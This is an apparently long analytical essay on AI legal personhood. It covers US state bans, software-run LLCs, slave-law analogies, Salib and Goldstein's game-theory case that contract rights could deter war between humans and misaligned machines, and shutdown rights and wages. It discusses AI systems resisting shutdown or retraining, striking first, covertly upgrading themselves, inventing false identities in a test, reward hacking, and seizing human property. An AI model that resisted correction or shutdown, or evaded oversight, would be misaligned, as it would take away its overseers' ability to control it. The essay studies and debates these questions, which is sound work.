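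Wright's last argument is that granting rights to robots could undermine human rights. Words such as "autonomy" and "person" have thin senses and full ones. A driverless car is autonomous in the thin sense that it drives unaided, whereas Kant reserved autonomy for beings that can overcome their own desires. Wright fears that lawmakers will grant robots rights based on the thin senses and that people will later notice the sacrifice involved, since rights are meant to hold even when overriding them would make people better off. They might eventually ask why they should suffer for something they regard as a mere arrangement of matter. If they were materialists, they would have to regard themselves in the same way, as what the physicist Stephen Hawking called "chemical scum", so after withdrawing the robots' rights they would have no principled reason to keep their own.

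This argument depends surprisingly little on robots. If materialism undermines rights, it threatens human rights even in a world without robots, and banning robot rights would not remove the threat. Wright must also claim that living with robot rights would make people notice the problem, and he offers no evidence for that.

The history of corporate rights is some evidence against Wright's view. Hubbard recounts that in 1886 the chief justice of the United States announced, without giving reasons, that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. Over the next century and a half, American courts and legislatures greatly expanded the rights of individual human beings. Apparently a constitution can recognize both limited and full persons without people confusing the two. The comparison is imperfect, because hardly anyone thinks companies deserve their rights,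 whereas Wright's robots would deserve theirs, but it still puts the burden of proof on Wright.

The argument also relies on the belief that suffering matters in creatures made of matter, even though it puts that belief in doubt. Wright's materialists must still hold the belief, because they withdraw rights from robots to spare themselves avoidable suffering. If they are right that suffering matters, human interests still matter even if materialism is true. Materialism might undermine the idea that rights override welfare, but philosophers who put welfare first have rejected that idea for two hundred years, for reasons that have nothing to do with robots.

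Legislators have made a cruder version of the same claim. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the lawmakers behind the bans in Idaho and Utah seem to have believed that granting personhood to anything except *Homo sapiens* dilutes the rights of humans. Yampolskiy (2018) recalls in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* that when Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, women objected that it had more rights than many Saudi women. Granting the robot citizenship was insulting, but it took no right away from any woman. Rights for machines dilute the rights of humans when the two compete for the same thing, such as influence over an election. Wright's concern about copied voters is therefore a much better reason for caution than his fears about thin personhood.

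### Electronic persons and the American bans

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most advanced ones might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control, which is autonomy in Wright's thin sense. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea of electronic persons in 2018. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

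Some American states have forbidden legal personhood for machines. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee joined them in April 2026, when its ban became Public Chapter 781, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

AI was a minor concern in the first of these laws. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* describes a bill against efforts to protect nature by giving it legal rights. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that the bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. By 2026 machines had become the main target. In a Tennessee House GOP statement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026),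 the sponsors of Tennessee's bill pointed to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and to attempts to run chatbots for public office.

State laws deny AI personhood in different ways. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Tennessee changed the definition of "person" in its code to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water, the weather or astronomical objects. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations either of an individual or of any other legal person. Utah's ban therefore covers a status like a company's as well as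 one like a human's, and it prevents the state from imposing a person's obligations on an AI system even if that would be useful.

Other states have considered bans without adopting them. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026; its sponsor, Cody Maynard, had said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the bill in April, but it seems to have gone no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had hardly any AI rules and that Maynard hoped to revive some of his ideas. Bills were then pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would also stop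 people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

A legislature that bans AI personhood by ordinary vote can repeal the ban the same way, so The Regulatory Review overstates the effect of these laws when it objects that each one closes the question permanently. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, sued in 2025 to overturn Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) points out that the governmental entities the law covers include the courts and the legislature itself. But since the legislature can repeal the law, the ban in practice binds judges and local officials. If a machine that passed Hubbard's test petitioned a Utah court for its freedom, the judge could not grant it, however persuasive the evidence, until the legislature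 changed the law.

### A company with nobody in it

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software could gain most of the practical benefits of personhood under existing law by running a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is an American form of business whose owners can arrange its management largely as they please through a contract called an operating agreement.

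Suppose Anna sets up two such companies, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's operating agreement requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and Beta's gives a second program the same control over Beta. Anna then makes each company a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each is now the other's only member, and no human belongs to either. Anna needs two companies because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often ninety days.

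Each program directs a legal person, which can own property, hire lawyers, sue and claim freedom of speech, without becoming a legal person itself. Yampolskiy stresses that the programs need not be intelligent. They could trade shares by a few fixed rules, or make decisions at random.

The owners of an ordinary company can replace its managers or wind it up, and Hubbard mentions this power as one reason corporate personhood is so limited. Anna's companies have no owners except each other. Yampolskiy worries that they would also never die or divide their wealth among heirs, and that they could use their growing fortunes to gain political power through unlimited campaign spending.

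The scheme depends on courts accepting it, and they might not. A judge could decide that two companies that own only each other have no real members, or that legislators who wrote flexible rules for human businesses never meant to allow businesses without humans. The companies would also need somebody to file their annual reports and keep their servers running, and a person who controls the servers can switch the programs off regardless of the operating agreement.

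The state bans probably would not stop Anna. Idaho's law prevents the state from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, but Alpha is a company, and the same section preserves the status of business entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Tennessee's definition would keep software from being a member or manager wherever the statute requires a person, but Alpha's member is Beta, which counts as a person. Utah's ban on recognising personhood "in" artificial intelligence gives a judge more room to look past the company's legal form. Ohio's bill addresses the problem more directly because it would bar AI from serving as a manager or owning property, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. Even under that bill, Anna could hire a human manager to sign whatever the program produced.

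Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments would struggle to eliminate such companies. Jurisdictions compete for the fees and business that registrations bring, and a company can move its registration quickly and cheaply. If one state required human controllers, software-run companies could register in another that didn't. Many governments also don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge. LoPucki expected these entities to do best in crime, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage.

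The argument is convincing about registration but less convincing about what comes afterwards. A company registered on a distant island still needs banks, customers and suppliers, and the countries where these are based can refuse to deal with companies that have no identifiable human controller. Banks already have to ask who controls many of the companies that open accounts with them. But these checks catch only some of the human criminals who hide behind front companies, and there is little reason to expect them to work better against software with a hired front man.

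### What slave law shows

Slavery is the largest body of evidence on how well law can control beings fully as capable as their owners. Chesterman discusses proposals by Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo to adapt for AI the Roman *peculium*, a fund of money or goods that a master let a slave manage. The master legally owned the fund, but slaves used it to run shops, ships and banks. People who traded with the slave could sue the master, generally only up to the value of the fund, and Pagallo calls it a sort of "proto-limited liability company". A similar arrangement would let an AI system trade with a fixed sum while its owner kept the title and a limited share of the risk. Chesterman replies that legislatures can create such structures today without reviving the law of slavery.

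The *peculium* shows that capable agents can do complicated business without being legal persons, but not that their legal status kept them under control, because Roman masters relied on much more than ownership. Under a decree of AD 10, if a slave murdered his master, the authorities tortured and executed the slaves who had been under the same roof and failed to help him. Tacitus records that about 400 slaves were executed after one murder in AD 61. Masters also offered rewards, and many slaves saved from their *peculium* to buy their freedom. In the American South, slaveholders depended on armed patrols, and in 1740, the year after a rebellion, South Carolina made it a crime to teach slaves to write.

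Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, shows what happened when force failed. French law classed the colony's slaves as movable property. They outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one, and in 1791 they revolted. For two years the planters kept formal control but lost effective control of much of the north. French commissioners abolished slavery there in 1793, largely because they needed the rebels' help in a war.

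These cases support Hubbard's remark about relative power, but slaves differ from machines both morally and in how they can be controlled. Slaves were human beings whose suffering nobody could honestly doubt. Machines may be easier to control in some ways, because software owners can, to some extent, inspect a system's internal workings, restore it to an earlier state and test a thousand copies before trusting one. Slaveholders could do none of this. Slaves also wanted to be free, whereas a machine might not want anything. But machines could be harder to control in other ways. Slaves were no more intelligent than their masters, could not copy themselves to another country overnight, and feared pain, death and the sale of their children. There is no historical precedent for controlling a machine that is more intelligent than its owner and fears none of these things.

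### What a ban changes

A ban on AI personhood has its clearest effects in court. If a system earns money by trading, the money belongs to the people or companies that own or operate it, and a judge can order a bank to hand it over. If the university in Hubbard's story decides to shut the computer system down, the system cannot ask a court for an injunction. Anyone the system injures can sue its makers or operators, who cannot argue that the machine should be sued instead. These advantages would matter even if no machine ever resisted its owner.

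But a ban does not change what a machine can do. A program with no right to own money can still hold the secret keys that move a digital currency, and an owner who wins the money in court still needs those keys to move it. Mythos 5 had no legal rights when it invented false identities in the British test. A ban also does not require owners to keep the control that the law gives them. A firm can legally let its software run for months without checking it, just as it can neglect any other property.

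Firms that are liable for the damage their machines cause have a reason to monitor them and to make sure they can stop them. Legal subordination can therefore help keep machines under control before anything goes wrong. But the incentive is limited by the owner's assets. A start-up worth $10 million can lose no more than $10 million, whether its system wrecks a warehouse or a national power grid.

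## Would granting machines some rights make humans safer?

Hubbard suspected that refusing machines legal rights could give them a reason to seek dominance. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, turned this suspicion into a formal model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that legal subordination pushes people and capable machines towards war, and that both sides would have a reason to keep the peace if machines held private law rights, such as the right to make contracts.

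The argument applies to misaligned systems that can predict what people will do and plan around it, and that have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, and a high-power system could reliably defeat them. A moderately powerful system, with roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin, would have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in trying. The argument does not require machines to be conscious or to deserve anything.

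Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to be misaligned because developers shape a machine's goals only indirectly, by rewarding some of its behaviour in training. One program trained to race a boat in a video game was rewarded for hitting balloons along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few balloons, and never finished the race. Almost any goal also gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off.

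### Why each side might strike first

Suppose a company owns a machine whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company owns all of the machine's time and everything it earns, so anything the machine does for its own purposes is a loss to the company. The company will want to retrain or delete it, as software firms do with faulty products, and the state will help if the machine resists.

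A machine that can reason strategically will anticipate being shut down. Harming one chief executive would only bring reprisals from everybody else, so if the machine acts at all, it has reason to disable people permanently. People who understand this have reason to act first. The company keeps the benefits of a successful shutdown, but if the machine retaliates, the public suffers too.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between humans and machines. Each side can attack the other or ignore it by leaving it alone. Attacking means trying to stop the other side from ever pursuing its goals, which for humans includes shutting machines down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The numbers in the table are invented, and each cell gives the humans' result first.

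| | Machines attack | Machines ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the machines don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the machines do attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for humans either way, and the same is true for the machines. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everybody worse off.

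The result depends on the assumption that a one-sided attack yields more than mutual peace. If it yielded 2,500, each side would prefer to leave the other alone if it expected the same in return. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a game of that kind. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it a good test for a remedy. But this choice also builds in the conclusion that today's law leads to war, so the model is weak evidence for it.

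### Why neither threats nor mercy would help

Criminal law discourages violence by threatening to punish people who commit it. Much as with a prisoner awaiting execution, that threat would not deter a machine that already expects its owner to delete it, because no court could make its prospects worse.

A legislature could instead give machines a right not to be needlessly shut down, deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein call this the wellbeing approach, because people who propose such rights usually worry that machines might suffer. A company that owns a machine could still make it work almost entirely for the company. In their example, the right reduces what people get from exploiting an obedient machine from 5,000 to 3,500, and raises what the machine gets from nothing to 1,500. The machine then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people still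 do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone.

This peace is strange because it depends on people continuing to exploit the machine. If they left it alone instead, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

It is also fragile. The protection must be worth more than 1,000 to the machine, or the machine does better by fighting. People must still get more than 3,000 after providing the protection, or they do better by leaving the machine alone and exposing themselves to attack. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack was originally worth more than 4,000. If it was worth 3,999, the two sides remain in a prisoner's dilemma under any version of the right.

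The machine would also have little reason to believe the promise. Everything the right gives the machine comes from people, so they would gain by withdrawing it. If machines are growing stronger, people also have a reason to break the promise soon, while they can still win. Historians have explained some wars between states in this way, including the First World War. A machine that foresaw such a betrayal would attack first, so the right would have achieved nothing.

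### How trade changes the game

Courts can enforce small bargains between people and machines. For example, a machine might design a vaccine for a company in exchange for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. A peace treaty between people and machines would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won the war, nobody would be left to sue, and perhaps no court to sue in.

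Trade also involves a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does. If only one does, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Because each expects the other to cheat, they make no deal. Contract law changes the payoffs by letting the victim sue. A breach now leaves each with 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

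Today a machine could not rely on any such bargain. Its customer could refuse to pay, and its owner could lawfully take whatever it earned. Contract rights would therefore be of little use without property rights to protect its earnings. The machine would also need a right to sue for harm, because otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy it instead of paying. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign traders became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not recover a loan from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

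They do not want machines to have every right that people have. They see little need for machines to vote, since foreign companies and immigrants trade securely in many countries without voting. They think rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction would make people less safe, because a machine could use these rights to gain power quickly or in secret.

A contract benefits both sides, unlike a right not to be deleted, so people would lose something by withdrawing machines' right to make contracts. Each exchange gives each side a payoff of only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack ends all dealings between the two sides, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

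### How patient and trusting would the two sides have to be?

The figure of 1,667 is based on valuing a gain in the distant future as highly as a gain today. If each side instead values a gain one round away at d times the same gain now, where d is less than 1, trading forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d). This exceeds 5,000 only if d is greater than 0.9994.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed before cooperation became the better choice. That is true only if the discount factor, d, is above the threshold. If d is 0.999, trade that lasts forever is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges would make trade worth more than an attack.

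The condition is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With one exchange a day, they could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade, which requires little patience. The limit falls to 0.7% a year with one exchange a month. Since many exchanges would happen at once, comparing a year's gains with the prize for attacking is more useful. A machine that discounts by 5% a year would prefer to trade if it gained more than 250 a year, which is 5% of the 5,000 prize. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts between people and machines, and on that scale the condition could well be met.

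A machine has to discount future gains for risk as well as impatience. It might expect a government to revoke its rights, or a newer machine to take its customers. If it sees a 10% chance each year that something like this will end trade, it has to discount future gains by roughly another 10% per year.

The model also overstates how secure peace would be after a long period of trade. An attacker's total is 5,000 however long it has traded beforehand, as if attacking wiped out everything it had already gained. But a machine that wants only to discover prime numbers, which Salib and Goldstein imagine elsewhere, would still have its primes after a war. Its decision should depend on how much trade lies ahead, so people can't assume they are safe after the 1,667th exchange.

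If both sides knew when trade would end, peace might break down before then. Each would have reason to attack in the final round, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game must have no fixed end. Their appendix does show cooperation in a game of only three rounds, in which three exchanges bring each side 12 and a one-sided attack brings 10. But a side that attacked in the third round and kept the 8 it had earned in the first two would finish with 18.

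Even if trade is worth more than war, each side still has to trust the other. Let V be the total value of lasting trade to each side. The game then looks like this:

| | Machines attack | Machines trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | V, V |

If V is more than 5,000, neither side gains by attacking while the other trades. But mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gains nothing by holding back. Let p be the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is worth pV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better only if p exceeds 1,000/(V − 4,000).

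| Value of trade to each side (V) | Exchanges needed without discounting | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | 17% |

Trade worth slightly more than an attack therefore does almost nothing to keep the peace, because each side would have to be nearly certain that the other would trade. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is "risk dominant", meaning here that a player who thinks the other side equally likely to trade or attack should trade. In this game, that holds only if V is above 6,000. In their three-round example, such a player would be indifferent between the two. Their argument is much stronger if trade is worth several times as much as war, and they expect its value to become enormous.

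They also cite evidence that trade makes conflict between humans less likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is clearer evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of cities, but it measured votes rather than violence. Studies of states generally find that trade makes war less likely, though Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, the parties were humans of similar ability, and neither side could expect to stop needing the other within a few years.

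### Law as a meeting point

Salib and Goldstein doubt that the value of trade would be enough to get humans and machines trading without legal support. A judge who saw the point of enforcing a machine's contract would still follow a statute that treated the machine as property. A company wouldn't open a bank account for an obsolete model out of regard for humanity's long-term interests. Legislation takes time, so waiting for the right rules to appear in an emergency would be foolish.

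Salib and Goldstein add that law could help even if it changed none of the payoffs, by showing each side what the other intends to do. A written limit on a ruler's power can likewise show citizens whether others would join them in resisting. In this game, granting rights would raise p. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant machines private law rights as soon as the machines can benefit from using them. At that stage people could still take everything a machine produces, so giving up a share would be a convincing sign of good intentions. The American bans on AI personhood send the opposite signal.

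But people could take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein respond to the danger of granting rights too early by saying that people would unite to override those rights if machines did something frightening. This is reassuring for people, but a machine could conclude that its rights would last only until the public became frightened. That might not matter if the machine expected people to punish only machines that attacked. However, frightened legislators might not be so careful, especially if they could not tell one machine from another.

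Rights would also make punishment possible. A machine with savings and customers has something to lose, so a court could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding machines to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Machines might also have to keep records of how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

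Under this scheme, the penalty would depend on how much a violation helped a machine become ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Such penalties would have to be large. If a secret upgrade is worth 100 to a machine and inspectors catch one upgrade in ten, a fine has to exceed 1,000 to deter it. A machine that owns 300 cannot pay that, although losing the right to trade might be a bigger loss. And if the upgrade made the machine strong enough to defy the courts, nobody could collect the fine. These duties can work only if inspectors notice a machine's growing power while the courts can still act.

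### Who are the players?

The model treats humanity as one player and machines as another, which leaves out the conflict between the company that owns a machine and everyone else. If the machine sells a vaccine to a hospital and keeps the proceeds, the hospital and its patients gain, but the company loses the income it would have had as owner. The company might prefer to delete the machine even if trade is best for humanity, and Salib and Goldstein rely on the law to stop it from doing so.

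A company that expected to lose its machines' earnings might also decide not to build machines that qualified for rights, or might conceal their abilities. Hubbard's idea that a machine could repay the cost of its creation as a debt would reduce this problem, but the company would still lose most of the profit. If companies responded by building fewer misaligned machines, people might be safer for a reason the model leaves out, but concealment would make people less safe.

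Salib and Goldstein argue that the machines can be treated as one player because copies of one system may share its goals and coordinate well, and because the first such system might discourage investment in others. If neither is true, peace will depend on many separate decisions. If a thousand independent machines each had a one in ten thousand chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be nearly 10%. A single machine would be weaker than all of them together, so its attack would be more likely to fail, but the attack could still frighten people into withdrawing rights from the rest.

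Having many machines could also help people. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that machines would value a legal order partly because it would protect them from each other. A machine with property to lose would have a reason to side with people against an attacker. The proposal goes further than Salib and Goldstein's by giving each machine ownership of its own weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and by making these rights as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It leaves open how the law should tell one machine from another when machines can copy themselves, a question courts would have to answer before they could say which copy owned property or owed a fine.

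### Rights that make machines stronger

Private law rights would let machines become rich, and they could then buy better hardware, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could make humans less safe in one kind of case. A moderately powerful machine might trade peacefully for years, use the proceeds to become a high-power machine, and then attack humans who no longer had any chance of winning.

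They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, war is practically certain if machines have no rights, so rights can only prevent or delay it. Their conclusion is much less secure if war is only possible. Suppose people have a 50% chance of losing a war fought now, but would certainly lose a later war against machines that had grown rich. If war is certain without rights, people face a 50% chance of defeat, and granting rights helps if the chance of a later war is below 50%. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, people face a 10% chance of defeat, and granting rights helps only if the chance of a later war is below 10%.

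Trade could also revive the fear of a rising power, which made promises of wellbeing rights hard to believe. Salib and Goldstein say contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain, but the balance of power can still shift, as when a poor country grows rich by exporting to its rivals. If machines turned their earnings into power faster than people did, people would have a growing incentive to attack while they could still win. The duties not to gain power are therefore as important to the scheme as the rights.

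Rights would not restrain a high-power machine that could easily defeat people and had no use for their work. Salib and Goldstein write of this case, "We are dead either way." They think a machine would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, because people could still have something to sell to machines that were better than them at everything.

For machines below that level, war would still destroy resources. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% on average from fighting, so any peaceful division that gave each more than 40% would suit both.

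If the machines' chance of victory rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%. Peace would still be possible, but only on terms that left people with less than 28%, and perhaps little more than 8%. Hubbard's *modus vivendi* is a peace of this kind. People could survive under it without final authority over anything the machines did, and might even grow richer if the total grew fast enough.

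People could try to make war worse for machines. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if machines attacked, which would hurt the machines more than it hurt people. They note that even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time would make attacking riskier for the machines. But if the machines saw either system as preparation for a first strike, it could reduce the trust that trade requires.

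### Could people still switch off a machine with rights?

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI, opposes rights for machines because he thinks such rights would make it illegal to turn off dangerous ones. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* quotes his warning to the Guardian that, if AI systems had rights, "we're not allowed to shut them down".

Much depends on whether machines would be juridical persons, like companies, or natural persons, like human beings. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that the law can abolish the juridical persons it creates, but it only recognises natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are. States usually recognise a natural person by registering a birth, which gives the child what international lawyers call a legal identity. This brings rights to life,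 due process and freedom from slavery.

Salib and Goldstein model their private law rights on those of companies. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that this kind of status creates no special problem because the state can switch off a company by dissolving it. Dissolution ends the legal person but doesn't stop the software. If a court dissolved one of Anna's companies, the program that ran it would continue until somebody stopped the server. Private owners would also lose some formal control, because a machine that could sue for intentional harm could sue an owner who tried to delete it. A statute that gave machines these rights would have to specify who could order a shutdown and on what grounds.

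The harder case is a machine that the law recognises as a natural person. Alexander and Simon assume that it would have a fundamental right to continue existing. They argue that this right would rule out most permanent deletions but not temporary shutdowns, because the machine can resume where it stopped if engineers save its weights and current state. A temporary shutdown would therefore restrict only the machine's liberty, and the law already lets governments restrict people's liberty through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric care.

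In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to decide how much procedure a person should get in such cases by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. A reversible suspension does limited damage, a later hearing can correct a mistake, and the government could hardly have a stronger interest than preventing a catastrophe. Under this test, officials could probably suspend a dangerous machine first and hold the hearing afterwards.

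Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted AI without rights of its own should watch for danger and suspend machines under published rules. A board of people and machines would then review each case, with an agent representing the suspended machine. The government would have to justify the suspension at regular intervals. If the law allowed deletion at all, it would require a criminal trial and the same standards as the death penalty.

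So Bengio seems to exaggerate what the law would have to include. But a right to a hearing would still matter, because a capable machine might argue its case better than the government, appeal every decision and win public sympathy. A recall of a faulty model might also involve millions of copies, each with a claim to a hearing. Legislators could allow one hearing for all the copies, although copies that had developed differently might object.

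None of this ensures that a machine can be switched off. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that safety researchers worry less about legal permission than about whether a capable machine would let anyone turn it off. They think a machine would be more willing if it were guaranteed revival. Suppose a machine has a 40% chance of escaping if it resists, and expects to be deleted if it fails. It will resist if accepting shutdown also means deletion, but it will do better by accepting if it is more than 40% sure that it will be revived and able to carry on as before.

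That would take a lot of trust in people. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which shows that storage is affordable, but keeping a model's weights doesn't commit the company to running it again. A promise to wake a machine has the weakness that Salib and Goldstein found in wellbeing rights, because keeping the promise burdens people, who could save money or avoid danger by breaking it. Even if people kept the promise, a machine suspended halfway through a ten-year project might be woken after the project had become pointless.

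Retraining is a more serious difficulty. Alexander and Simon suggest it as a possible treatment for dangerous machines during quarantine. They compare it to compulsory psychiatric treatment and say that courts should scrutinise it closely. Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack, because a machine with new goals will no longer pursue the old ones. A machine that cared mainly about its goals would gain little from a promise to preserve it if humans could still change those goals.

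The guarantee might not cover the most dangerous machines. Alexander and Simon would reserve natural personhood for systems that are inclined to act morally and can keep promises. They concede that a system nobody could align would probably not qualify and would presumably resist being switched off.

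## Would human property rights survive machines that outproduce people?

The peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for would last as long as people and machines have things to sell each other. Most people have little to sell except their work. If machines came to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, people might still live as rentiers, on income from what they owned, as landlords live on rent. But all of humanity could live this way only if machines that didn't need human work kept respecting human property.

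### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect human work to keep its value often rely on comparative advantage, a theorem usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, who set it out in 1817. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose a machine can do 100 repairs or 1,000 designs in an hour, and a person can do one repair or one design. The machine gives up ten designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives her five designs in exchange for a repair, it ends up with five more designs than if it had done the repair itself, and she gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one.

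Both gain because the machine's time is scarce. Now suppose anybody can have another machine-hour for 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, a price that includes the hardware. The machine does a hundred repairs in that hour, so each costs 0.2 kWh, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the one repair she can do in an hour. In an eight-hour day she earns at most 1.6 kWh. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentions in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. That comes to 2.4 kWh a day, which is more than she earns and doesn't include housing or the energy it takes to grow food.

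The theorem still holds here. Her 0.2 kWh would buy ten designs, and she could have made only one herself, so she gains from trade. But the theorem only compares trading with not trading, and she may be unable to live on either. Matthew Barnett makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a technology that can replace human workers in every task. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that there are fewer horses than there used to be. Horses could still pull carts after trucks arrived, but their work was often worth less than the price of their hay.

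The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives a similar ceiling on wages for a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In the long run, a worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If replacing her takes c units of computing and each unit adds A to output, her wage cannot exceed A × c, however large the economy becomes. Labour's share of total income therefore falls towards zero.

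Restrepo explains why machines would eventually take over even the essential tasks that Ricardo's theorem might seem to leave to people. The machines' output would grow with computing power while human output stayed fixed, so the human tasks would limit growth in everything else until automating them became worthwhile. People might keep work that growth does not depend on, and his examples are crafts, hospitality and live performance.

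Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much to work outside that zone. The argument assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, but the zone would also have to outbid the rest of the economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to make both more plentiful.

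Barnett is less hopeful about land. In the kind of model he uses, if land earns a tenth of all income and the supply of both workers and capital grows a thousandfold, wages fall by half unless technology doubles productivity. He thinks technology could keep up for many years but not forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. He guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

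This might take a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps Restrepo's framework but allows for physical tasks that need far more computing than mental ones. In that model, people keep physical work for a long time, and permanently if computing power stops growing. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Salib and Goldstein point out that as factories became more productive, manufacturing's share of the economy shrank, so tasks that resist automation can take a growing share of spending. These effects would keep wages up while some tasks remained hard to automate, but not once a new machine could do any of those tasks for less than a person needs to survive.

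Suppose the repairer also owns land with solar panels that yield 100 kWh a day. A machine could do 500 repairs with that electricity, while she could do eight in a day herself, so she can earn over sixty times as much by selling the electricity as by working. A machine that has to respect her property will buy from her, but one that doesn't will do better by taking the land. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Americas, where Europeans did not necessarily value the inhabitants' labour more than the land they lived on. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage leads an AI to trade with people only if something else already protects them.

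### A nation to retire in

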